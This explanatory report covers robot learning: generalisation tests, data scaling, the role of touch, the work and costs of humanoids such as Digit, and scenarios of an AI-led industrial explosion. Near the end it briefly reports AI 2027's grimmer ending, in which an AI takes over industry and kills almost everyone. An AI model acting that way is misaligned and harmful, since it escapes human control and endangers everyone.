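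Xiao and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 12 models they tested. The average score was 32.9% on tasks that resembled the training data and 7.2% on tasks that did not. When an unfamiliar task required a new combination of abilities, the average was 2.8%, and nine models scored zero. One of the models, SimpleVLA-RL, scored 8.0% overall, although its reported success rate on LIBERO is 99.1%.

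Developers can often repair a weakness once they know about it. Xiao and colleagues used their results to choose extra training examples for π0.5, then tested it on situations they had kept out of the training. Its score for generalisation rose by 72.4 points, and its score under one combination of disturbances rose by 31.8. Training on LIBERO-Plus, which varies one factor at a time, raised the second score by only 10.9 points, even though it used more examples. Low scores therefore don't show that these models are incapable of the tasks, but somebody has to discover what the robot can't do and collect the right examples. In a customer's home, the customer will usually be the first to discover a weakness.

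## Will more data give robots dexterity?

Dexterity is skilled control of objects with the hands and fingers, such as sliding one playing card off a deck. More data is making robots better at handling objects, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amounts tested. But experiments with touch sensors suggest that cameras miss some of the information a robot needs.

The hope that data alone will be enough comes from language models, which improved steadily as developers trained them on more text. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) notes that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the biggest models now train on tens of trillions. Robots have no comparable stock of ready-made data.

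### How much does extra data help?

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained versions of a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of film from cameras on people's heads. Software estimated the position of the hands, and the model learned to predict their next movements. Its lowest error on recordings kept out of training followed a simple formula almost exactly:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

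*D* is the amount of film, presumably in thousands of hours, because measuring it in hours would make the error negative. The error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000.

The researchers then tuned each version on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task and tested it on a robot with hands that each have 22 joints. The five tasks included separating a card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

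The formula implies diminishing returns, although Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of them. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data lowers the error only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The formula also predicts zero error at roughly 3 million hours, so the curve must flatten before then, but nobody knows at what point.

Other developers have found similar trends. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of straight-line relation for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), the success rate on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed constant.

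The largest published test comes from Generalist, a company with models to sell. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from people handling objects while wearing recording devices. Prediction error fell along a power law as the data grew, but models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion continued to improve. GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, used over half a million hours. Generalist reports that GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, after training on about an hour of robot data per task. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model with no earlier training averaged 19%. The company says not every task it tried reached 99%.

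### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but argues that this will take far longer than investors expect. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data he knew of held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to gather, so at that rate robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

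Simple arithmetic supports the first number. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, reads 126 million words a year. Over 100,000 years, that comes to 12.6 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, which fits Potter's figure for the biggest models.

Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-to-1 data gap is out of date if recordings of people count. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that NVIDIA has a million hours (114 years) of video with head and hand tracking and has released a tenth of it. Including all of it would shrink the gap to about 900 to 1. But Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motor commands, which most of the new data lacks, so the gap is still enormous by his definition.

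His weakest premise is that robots need as much data as chatbots. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says robots will need much more because they are more complex to train. But an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling objects, and GEN-1 reached 99% on three tasks with less than a thousandth of his 100,000 years of data.

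Robots can also use what chatbots have learned. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model choose a robot's movements directly, with no additional training. The model first used 40 demonstrations of each task to write guidance for itself. It then succeeded in 93.8% of attempts across five tasks, apparently all simulated.

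Goldberg proposes deploying robots now, using conventional engineering alongside learning, and collecting data from their work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The data comes from real robots, and customers help pay for it. But a robot that sorts packages learns mostly about packages, so it would have to move into related jobs one at a time.

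### What each source of data leaves out

The cheapest data usually contains the least information about the robot. A news report, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, describes how Generalist gives people wearable pincers that record small movements and images as they work. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites one unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of film costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare.

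| Source | Cost | Realism | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, because every hour takes a robot and an operator | The robot makes the movements itself | Usually touch, and often natural speed |
| Handheld or wearable grippers | Lower, because no robot is needed | Real objects, at human speed | The robot's own joints and motors, and most finger skills |
| Head-camera film | About 600–800 yuan an hour | Real jobs in real places, but hand positions are estimates | Forces, touch and the robot's limits |
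| Simulation | Low once somebody has built it | Good for walking, poor for contact | Tiny deformations and changes in friction |
| Robots' own practice | Partly pays for itself if the work is useful | Real movements with real consequences | Jobs the robot can't yet attempt |

Simulation can produce a lot of data quickly, and robots have learned to walk in it. Goldberg argues that it fails for handling objects because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This also supports Jonathan Hurst's warning about judging a robot's usefulness by its dancing.

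Goldberg was also pessimistic about video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he doubted that software could recover precise finger movements from flat pictures in the foreseeable future. *EgoScale* weakens this objection because the robot improved even though the estimates of hand positions were noisy. But *EgoScale* used head-camera recordings, which show hands much more consistently than most online videos do.

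Film of people also works better when combined with some robot data. Zheng and colleagues supplemented a large film collection with 50 hours of footage of people and four hours of a robot doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 88%. Versions trained without the large collection, or without the matched recordings, failed.

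### EgoHumanoid: people teach a robot about new places

EgoHumanoid tests whether recordings of people can prepare a walking robot for places it has never been. In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) teleoperated a Unitree G1 through four jobs in a laboratory: putting a pillow on a bed, throwing away rubbish, carrying a toy to another table, and putting a toy in a cart and pushing the cart away. They also recorded people doing the same jobs in homes, shops and other everyday settings while wearing a virtual-reality headset, body trackers and a camera.

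People and the G1 differ in height and shape, so the researchers used software to convert the human recordings. It redrew each image as if taken by the robot's lower camera and filled in the missing parts. It also turned arm movements into changes in hand position and reduced walking to a few simple commands. The researchers then trained one VLA on both sets of data.

In the places that only people had visited, the average score rose from about 31 out of 100 with robot data alone to 82 with both robot and human data. Each setting had 20 trials, scored with partial credit. In another test, in a new place, a policy trained only on robot data scored 57.5%, while one also trained on 300 human demonstrations from three places scored 82.5%. The score was lower when the 300 demonstrations came from fewer places.

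Human recordings were also quicker to make, taking 39.7 seconds each compared with 62.1 for teleoperation. Shi and colleagues call this roughly twice as fast, but it is closer to 1.6 times.

The results are better evidence about navigation than about dexterity. Tasks that depended mainly on walking gained more from human data, while those with more handling needed a larger share of robot data. The robot had trouble learning precise wrist rotations from people because the angle of a human hand doesn't correspond closely to that of a gripper. A pillow and a soft toy also don't require a precise grip.

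### Brooks's argument from touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data and that more of it won't give robots dexterity. In a September 2025 essay, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers within decades.

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech software cuts sound into short frames and splits it by frequency. Image networks look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, a design that Brooks traces to research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into tokens.
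2. Engineers could do this because people had long been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. No such tradition exists for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.
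4. Film records none of this, and teleoperation records very little.
5. Robots are also learning the wrong thing. A policy goes straight from the latest sensor readings to a movement, but a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The third step is well supported, though the match test is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The woman had learned to use matches with feeling in her fingers and had no time to practise without it. She also succeeded in the end. A robot that never had touch could learn other ways to do the job, perhaps with a camera on its wrist.

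### What happens when robots can feel?

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested that possibility with a real arm in 1,000 trials. They trained its policies on the same demonstrations of each task, about 200, while adding or removing touch pads and a wrist camera. The arm always had two other camera views. These are the success rates in three tasks, with 60 trials for each figure:

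| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Plugging in a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be chance. Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, which the arm managed 60% of the time either way. Cameras can therefore replace only some of what touch provides, at least with this amount of data. Yang and colleagues used only one type of robot and trained each policy once, so the exact percentages could easily change.

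Touch also improved results in other experiments. A robot in *Dex-X* (2026) picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts with touch, but only 11 without it. In *TouchWorld* (2026), removing touch hurt performance across six real tasks more than removing any other part of the system. With touch, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 99% of attempts at an insertion task. Without it, the model kept pressing down and retrying, and succeeded in 31%.

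The most ambitious test covers 12 delicate jobs, such as moving an egg and opening a lock. In *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg co-authored, a two-handed robot with touch sensors scored 65% on average. *EgoScale*, which used only cameras, scored 35%. Touch may not explain the whole difference, because T-Rex had also trained on 100 extra hours of robot data. T-Rex scored 35% at screwing in a light bulb, nine months after Goldberg told The Robot Report that no robot could change one. That is progress, but many people would expect a robot to manage it nearly every time.

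These results support Brooks on the importance of touch but weaken other parts of his argument. Yang and colleagues treated the readings from each pad as a small picture and fed them to a network designed for photographs, so touch doesn't always need its own engineered processing. But when Niu and colleagues added touch readings to π0.5, its score fell from 17% to 6%. Their own system compresses each finger's recent forces into a short code, which a fast network uses to adjust a slower plan. This design is close to what Brooks wanted in his fifth step.

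Video without touch data may also be more useful than he allows. T-Rex learned general hand movements from almost 23,000 hours of such video and needed only 100 hours of recordings with touch. *Dex-X* combined human videos with simulated touch. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses touch only in training. Its policies averaged 77.5% on four simulated tasks with cameras alone, but lost 19 points in a test that disturbed the camera.

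GEN-1 poses a different problem for Brooks because, if its figures are right, robots can do some profitable factory work without anything like a human sense of touch. Robots may become useful at many jobs long before they can do everything a hand can. Yang's pads have 512 sensing points each, about half the number of receptors in one fingertip, and IROS's *Scalable Tactile Sensing for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robotics workshop programme, says that robotic touch still lags far behind human touch in speed, coverage and robustness.

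### What would settle the argument?

An experiment to test this would have to vary both the amount of data and whether the robot has a sense of touch. Zheng and colleagues increased the data twentyfold but used only cameras, while Yang and colleagues added touch but kept the data fixed. A new experiment could train the same robot hand on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of data, with and without touch, and test it on jobs where the fingers hide the object. If the camera-only hand caught up with the touch-equipped one as the hours increased, more video would be enough for those jobs. If it levelled off at a lower score, Brooks would be right about them.

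There is already a hint that it would level off. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole and varied the gap between them. The number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the gap, *m* and *n* are constants, and *c* is the smallest gap the system can approach with any amount of data. For a 50% success rate, their figures work out at about 430 demonstrations with a 10 mm gap, 1,900 with 5 mm and 7,300 with 4 mm (taking the logarithm to base 2, which fits their other results). The limit *c* was 2.35 mm. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85 mm, while more direct demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. Better sensors and clearer examples moved the limit, but more examples of the same kind could not. The study didn't include touch, so it doesn't show how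 much further touch would lower the limit.

A simpler test would be to give a camera-only robot a box of matches. If it could reliably take one out and light it in about seven seconds, that would refute Brooks's claim that a robot needs touch for such work. If it took 28 seconds, like the woman with numb fingertips, cameras could replace touch only in tasks where speed didn't matter.

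## What paid work do humanoid and learning robots do today?

Humanoid robots in paid work mostly carry things, such as plastic boxes in warehouses and baskets of parts in factories. Each robot usually does one task behind a barrier. Makers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but most go to entertainers, researchers, schools and shops.

The number of robots shipped is a poor measure of how much factory work robots do. A shipped robot may dance at a shopping centre, sit in a laboratory or join a trial at a car plant, where engineers test whether it can do the job. A robot is in paid production when it does work, day after day, that the customer would otherwise pay a person to do.

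### Who buys humanoids?

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations in all of 2025, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the latest growth.

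For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, gives the firm's breakdown by use, which implies roughly these numbers:

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
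| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in six months. Many must have been for trials, because Counterpoint expected more industrial pilots to become large deployments only in the second half of the year. Some of the other demand comes from training robots. Leju, a Chinese maker that shipped 650 humanoids, supplies centres where people record demonstrations for robots to learn from.

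There is no agreed count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists another estimate of 19,100 for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. TechNode (2026), which also gives the total of 19,100, puts the share of "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, while Counterpoint puts factories and warehouses at 18%. The difference may be one of categories, since a robot that greets shoppers or performs for a fee could count as commercial.

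The factory share seems to be rising. IDC (2026), another research firm, wrote in April that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in manufacturing and logistics. Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would make up 72% of installations in 2027, but that looks unlikely now that theme parks and shops are leading the growth.

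### Digit carries baskets and totes

The best-documented humanoid in paid work is Digit, made by the American company Agility (Agility Robotics until March 2026). Agility had to publish its accounts before it listed on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, so outsiders can check some of its claims against its income.

One Digit robot works at a car-parts plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, owned by the German company Schaeffler. According to a Wall Street Journal report, reposted on a forum as *Humanoid robots, again*, the robot picks up an 11 kg basket of stamped bearing parts, carries it to a conveyor that feeds an industrial washing machine, and returns for the next basket about a minute later. It does this for eight hours a day. Schaeffler's *Welcome aboard Robo* says Digit has been loading and unloading the washing machine since early 2025.

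Digit cannot yet detect people, so it works inside a plexiglass enclosure. An Agility contractor watches it, according to Futurism's *Call The Sitter*, which also draws on the Journal's reporting. None of these accounts covers how often the contractor has to step in.

The humanoid robot Digit lifts plastic boxes called totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, for the logistics company GXO. It has moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At one tote a minute, this would take a single robot about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. GXO signed its commercial agreement for Digit in June 2024, after a trial.

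Digit is partly a learning robot, because Agility combines conventional control software with policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations and in simulation. It carries loads from known pick-up points to known conveyors, so it avoids most of the variation that makes learned skills less reliable in homes.

Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites in nearly three years, about as much as eleven people working full-time over the same period. Paradi Lab (2026), an investor posting on a trading site, puts the fleet at around 100 robots but gives no source. Komo's *Humanoid Robotics* reports that Toyota's Canadian subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to take seven.

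Digit's speed compared with a person's is also unknown. Rojas (2026) writes in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour and sets targets separately in each contract. Rojas also says it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, but doesn't explain where this figure comes from.

Agility's accounts suggest that customers have paid very little for Digit's labour so far. The company had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's reading of the filing, Sankar (2026) found that 87% of the sales came from selling robots outright. Any leasing income is included in the $213,349 reported for services, which would rent one robot for about 25 months at Agility's new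 rate of $8,500 a month. Nearly two-thirds of sales were to Agility's investors, including one that bought five robots for about $1 million.

Judging by these figures, factories are probably not yet renting humanoid labour on a large scale. However, the figures don't cover 2026, and early customers may have received discounts.

### Other robots on production lines

Figure's humanoids did a job that required more precision, loading sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts for some 30,000 cars over 11 months, in about 1,250 hours of work. That averages one car every two and a half minutes, compared with a target of 84 seconds. Time spent waiting for the line may explain part of the difference. Figure aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly, with no interventions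 in a shift.

In China, AgiBot's G2 robots work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, according to 杨. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has put a wheeled, two-armed robot through acceptance tests on a production line at the battery company CATL. UBTech delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, mostly to car and electronics companies. These are signs of industrial demand, but 杨 doesn't report any of the robots' hours or speeds, or how often people had to intervene, so we can't tell how much of a worker's job they do.

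Robots without a human shape have done far more paid work with learned skills than humanoids have. Ambi Robotics's sorting machines have handled about a thousand packages for every tote that GXO has said Digit moved. A package is easier to handle than a full tote, and Ambi has many more machines at work, but customers have been willing to pay for learned skills in simpler robots.

### Orders and production plans

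Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders for its next model, Digit 5. They all come from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots, with a customer that Agility has not named, according to GeekWire. The money depends on Agility meeting milestones and delivering certain features. The customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares, as its robots go into service. This incentive makes the order weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary purchase would be.

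In its filing, the company projects about 800 Digit 5 robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Early customers should get the Digit 5 in the first half of 2027. GXO plans to add Digit robots at two more warehouses early that year, starting with the current model.

GXO also has a plan with Apptronik, the American maker of a humanoid called Apollo. GXO could take up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed, but the plan commits it to far fewer. Tesla intends to mass-produce Optimus, but the research firm Omdia estimates that it shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000.

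UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would have to ship at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to meet the target.

### How many stops in a shift?

A robot that handles one part a minute handles 480 in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds with probability *q* each time, and every failure stops it until a person comes, the expected number of stops is

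480 × (1 − *q*)

| Success rate per part | Stops per shift | Chance of a shift with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.6 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.48, or one about every two shifts | 62% |
| 99.99% | 0.048, or one about every 21 shifts | 95% |

In a factory, a robot that attempts one task a minute and succeeds 99% of the time needs somebody to rescue it about every hour and 40 minutes. Paradi Lab puts Digit's success rate at Schaeffler and GXO at about 98%, again without a source. At one basket a minute, that would be about ten failures a shift, though Digit may recover from some of them by itself.

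Xiaomi said in March 2026 that humanoids in a trial at its car plant had fitted nuts for three hours, keeping up with a 76-second cycle and succeeding 90.2% of the time. A robot with that success rate would need a person beside it, because it would fail in about 37 of the roughly 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, or once every 13 minutes.

How often robots stop determines how many one attendant can look after. Suppose each stop takes ten minutes of the attendant's time, including the walk. At a 99% success rate, a robot stops 0.6 times an hour and needs six minutes of help, so one person can look after ten robots at most. At 99.9%, the limit rises to 100. The improvement hardly changes each robot's output, but it cuts supervision labour by nine-tenths.

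Some stops waste much more than ten minutes of an attendant's time. If a robot jams a welding fixture on a car line, the stations after it may soon run out of work, whereas if Digit drops a basket at Cheraw, the next ones can probably wait on the pallet. A factory can reduce this risk by keeping a few extra parts between stations.

### What does an hour of robot work cost?

In a hypothetical example from the researcher Damon Binder, a $30,000 robot works round the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 over the 168 hours in a week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

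This leaves out upkeep, supervision, charging and any difference in speed. It also assumes there is work to do at four o'clock on a Sunday morning. A fuller formula for the cost of a useful hour, meaning as much work as a person does in an hour, is

*C* = (*P*/*L* + *U* + *s* *w* *H*) / (*H* *a* *v*)

*P* is the price including installation, *L* is the robot's life in years and *U* is upkeep per year. *H* is the hours per year the robot is on duty, *a* is the share of those hours it spends working, and *v* is its speed relative to a person's. An attendant earns *w* an hour and spends a share *s* of each hour on this robot.

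Agility's filing supplies many of these values for Digit 5. A buyer would pay $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, and Agility assumes a life of five years. It compares the robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. The remaining inputs in this table are assumptions:

| How the robot works | Cost per useful hour | Time to pay for itself |
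|---|---|---|
| Round the clock, stopping only to charge | $10 | 13 months |
| 20 working hours a day, six days a week | $13 | 17 months |
| The same hours, at half a person's speed | $26 | 3.7 years |
| The same, with one attendant for ten robots | $32 | 5.5 years |
| One 40-hour shift a week, at a person's speed | $38 | 8 years |

The first row assumes Digit 5 meets Agility's target of working 90 minutes between nine-minute charges, or 91% of the time. Even then, it takes about nine times as long to pay for itself as Binder's robot. In the last two rows, it wears out before it pays for itself.

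Paradi Lab reports that Agility claims a payback time of about 1.1 years for a customer who buys a Digit. This matches the first row, so the claim probably assumes nearly continuous work at human speed.

Leasing costs more. Rojas calculates that a leased Digit costs about $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and $51 if it works 40 hours a week. It becomes cheaper than a human worker, at Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour, at about 68 hours a week. Sankar assumes a worker costs $24–28 an hour and finds that the robot has to work 300–350 hours a month, or roughly 70–80 a week, to compete. Both calculations assume that Digit is as fast as a person. At half speed, it would need to work about 135 hours a week to compete even with the more expensive worker.

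These figures also explain why published estimates vary so much. Rojas cites an estimate of $2 an hour from the consultancy Roland Berger, but it leaves out the cost of buying or leasing the robot. JPMorgan's estimate of $10–12, which Rojas also cites, is close to the best cases in the table.

How long a robot lasts is also uncertain. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots already at customers' sites, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar takes this as a sign that older models left service before reaching five years, though the filing doesn't identify the equipment that lost value. If a robot lasts three years instead of five, the cost in the second row rises from $13 to almost $18.

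Prices should fall if production grows. Materials for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000 at launch, and Agility hopes to cut this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000. Binder's price for a whole robot is what Agility hopes to pay for parts alone, at a volume far beyond anything it has built. If Digit 5 sold for $30,000, with the same charges for installation and upkeep, it would pay for itself in about four months on the schedule in the second row, and each year's upkeep would cost more than the robot.

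Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, is too harsh in seeing a mismatch between the roughly $100,000 a year that customers will pay and the $125,000 of materials in the current Digit, because the robot should last several years. Sankar calculates that a leased Digit 5 would earn back the cost of its materials in about 21 months. The more serious difficulty is that Agility has to pay for each robot before the fees arrive, and 1,000 robots would need $150 million of materials.

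If an employer can't find workers, a robot can be worth its cost even when a worker would be cheaper. Agility made this argument in testimony to the US Senate, citing a government projection of more than one million vacancies a year in manual warehouse jobs. But many vacancies arise when workers leave and are replaced, so the number of jobs that stay empty must be much smaller.

### Does a warehouse robot need legs?

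Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors in June, "We've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person" (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). The current Digit has birdlike legs and claw-like hands. Agility has made Digit 5's legs more human-like because that should help it lift heavy things from low down. Digit 5 should be able to lift 22.7 kg repeatedly and reach up to 2.2 metres.

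The job at Flowery Branch shows the appeal of this design. GXO already had mobile robots to bring the totes and conveyors to take them away, but something had to lift each tote from one to the other. A robot roughly the size and shape of a person can stand where a person would, so GXO could leave the rest of the warehouse mostly unchanged.

But neither this job nor the one at Cheraw seems to require climbing stairs or crossing rough ground. A wheeled robot that can raise and lower its arms could do the same work on a flat floor without having to balance. Galbot designed the machine it tested at CATL this way, specifically for industry and heavy loads. Market researchers count wheeled machines like Galbot's as humanoids, so even the shipment figures are weak evidence that customers want legs.

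The risk of a fall also makes it harder for legged robots to share a room with people. *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes an industry figure as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those are feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. Digit 5 is meant to detect people and avoid them, stop or sit down. According to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), the international safety standard for such robots is three or four years from approval.

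The blog Live in the Future estimates that moving a tote costs $0.53 with a humanoid like Digit, $0.60 with a person and $0.035 with a purpose-built warehouse robot from Brightpick. The humanoid is slightly cheaper than the person only because the estimate assumes that the humanoid moves 60 totes an hour and the person 45. If both moved 60, the person's cost would fall to $0.45, below the humanoid's.

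The cost advantage of the purpose-built Brightpick robot is much more secure. The blog unfairly assumes that it works every hour of the year and the humanoid only 4,000 hours, but on equal hours the Brightpick robot would still cost only about $0.08 a move. The comparison also favors the Brightpick robot by counting items picked for it but totes moved for the humanoid, and by leaving out the cost of rearranging a warehouse around a new system. Those costs would have to be very large to close a sevenfold gap at a busy site.

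A humanoid could still be the better choice where no single job takes enough hours to justify its own machine. A small factory might have 25 hours a week of unloading pallets, 25 of feeding a press and 20 of packing kits. A purpose-built robot for each job would sit idle most of the week, but one robot doing all three would work 70 hours, just enough for a leased Digit to break even. Agility lists unloading pallets, tending machines and assembling kits among its plans for Digit 5. For now, the robots at Cheraw and Flowery Branch each have one main job, the situation that most favors a purpose-built machine.

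## What do AI-led scenarios say will happen to factories?

In AI-led scenarios, factories change late and then very fast. AI takes over mental work first, including AI research. It then designs and controls robots, which build more robots and factories. This last step is usually called an industrial explosion, because each round of building adds capacity for the next.

### The dates for robots

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that AI agents had begun doing real mental work that year, that systems able to find new insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to carry out real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The robot Digit had arguably carried out such a task before he wrote, by loading a washing machine at Cheraw. Altman gave no date for his bolder idea. He suggested that people might have to make the first million humanoids "the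 old-fashioned way", but that those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make the rest.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much more specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a story about a fictional AI company. AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and is much better than people at every mental task by December. Then it turns to factories:

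- In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations. AI plans the factories there and directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.
- By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, nearly 190 times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026.
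- In late 2029, the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world.
- By early 2030, robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean. (This is the grimmer of two endings, and the AI kills almost everyone later that year.)

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that the zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and sooner if they could trade with the rest of the economy. They compare this with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They also note that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is weak evidence, because the factory buys its steel, glass and electronics from other companies, and a robot economy that had to copy itself would need to copy the steelworks and mines too.

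The dates are also less certain than they appear in the story. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median for the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If robots then followed at the story's pace, production would reach a million a month around early 2030. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

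### Why factories come second

The research organisation Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough note, that AI will automate physical work later than mental work because the most important mental tasks, such as AI research, are less varied. People also leave written records of how they do these tasks, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Software doesn't have to deal with friction, dirt or parts that slip.

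Forethought expects physical automation to go more slowly even once it starts. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to copy, because a company has to manufacture each humanoid even if the design is perfect, while a developer that has trained one capable AI system can soon run millions of copies.

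By these arguments, AI could become very capable before it affects the physical economy much. Sceptics often expect a more gradual course, in which AI improves a little, automates a few more chip factories and uses the extra chips to improve again. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, explains that *AI 2027* instead assumes smarter AI researchers can get more out of the chips they already have, so AI research doesn't have to wait for new factories.

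### A tenfold gain before the robots arrive

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who may wear cameras and microphones so that it can follow their work and advise them. In the second, robots replace the workers, and a network of factories can make all of its own parts. The third is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things nearly as fast as physics allows.

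The first stage needs no better robots, so it could begin soon after AI automates mental work. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Good advice could make the average worker as productive as the best, for a gain of about two times.
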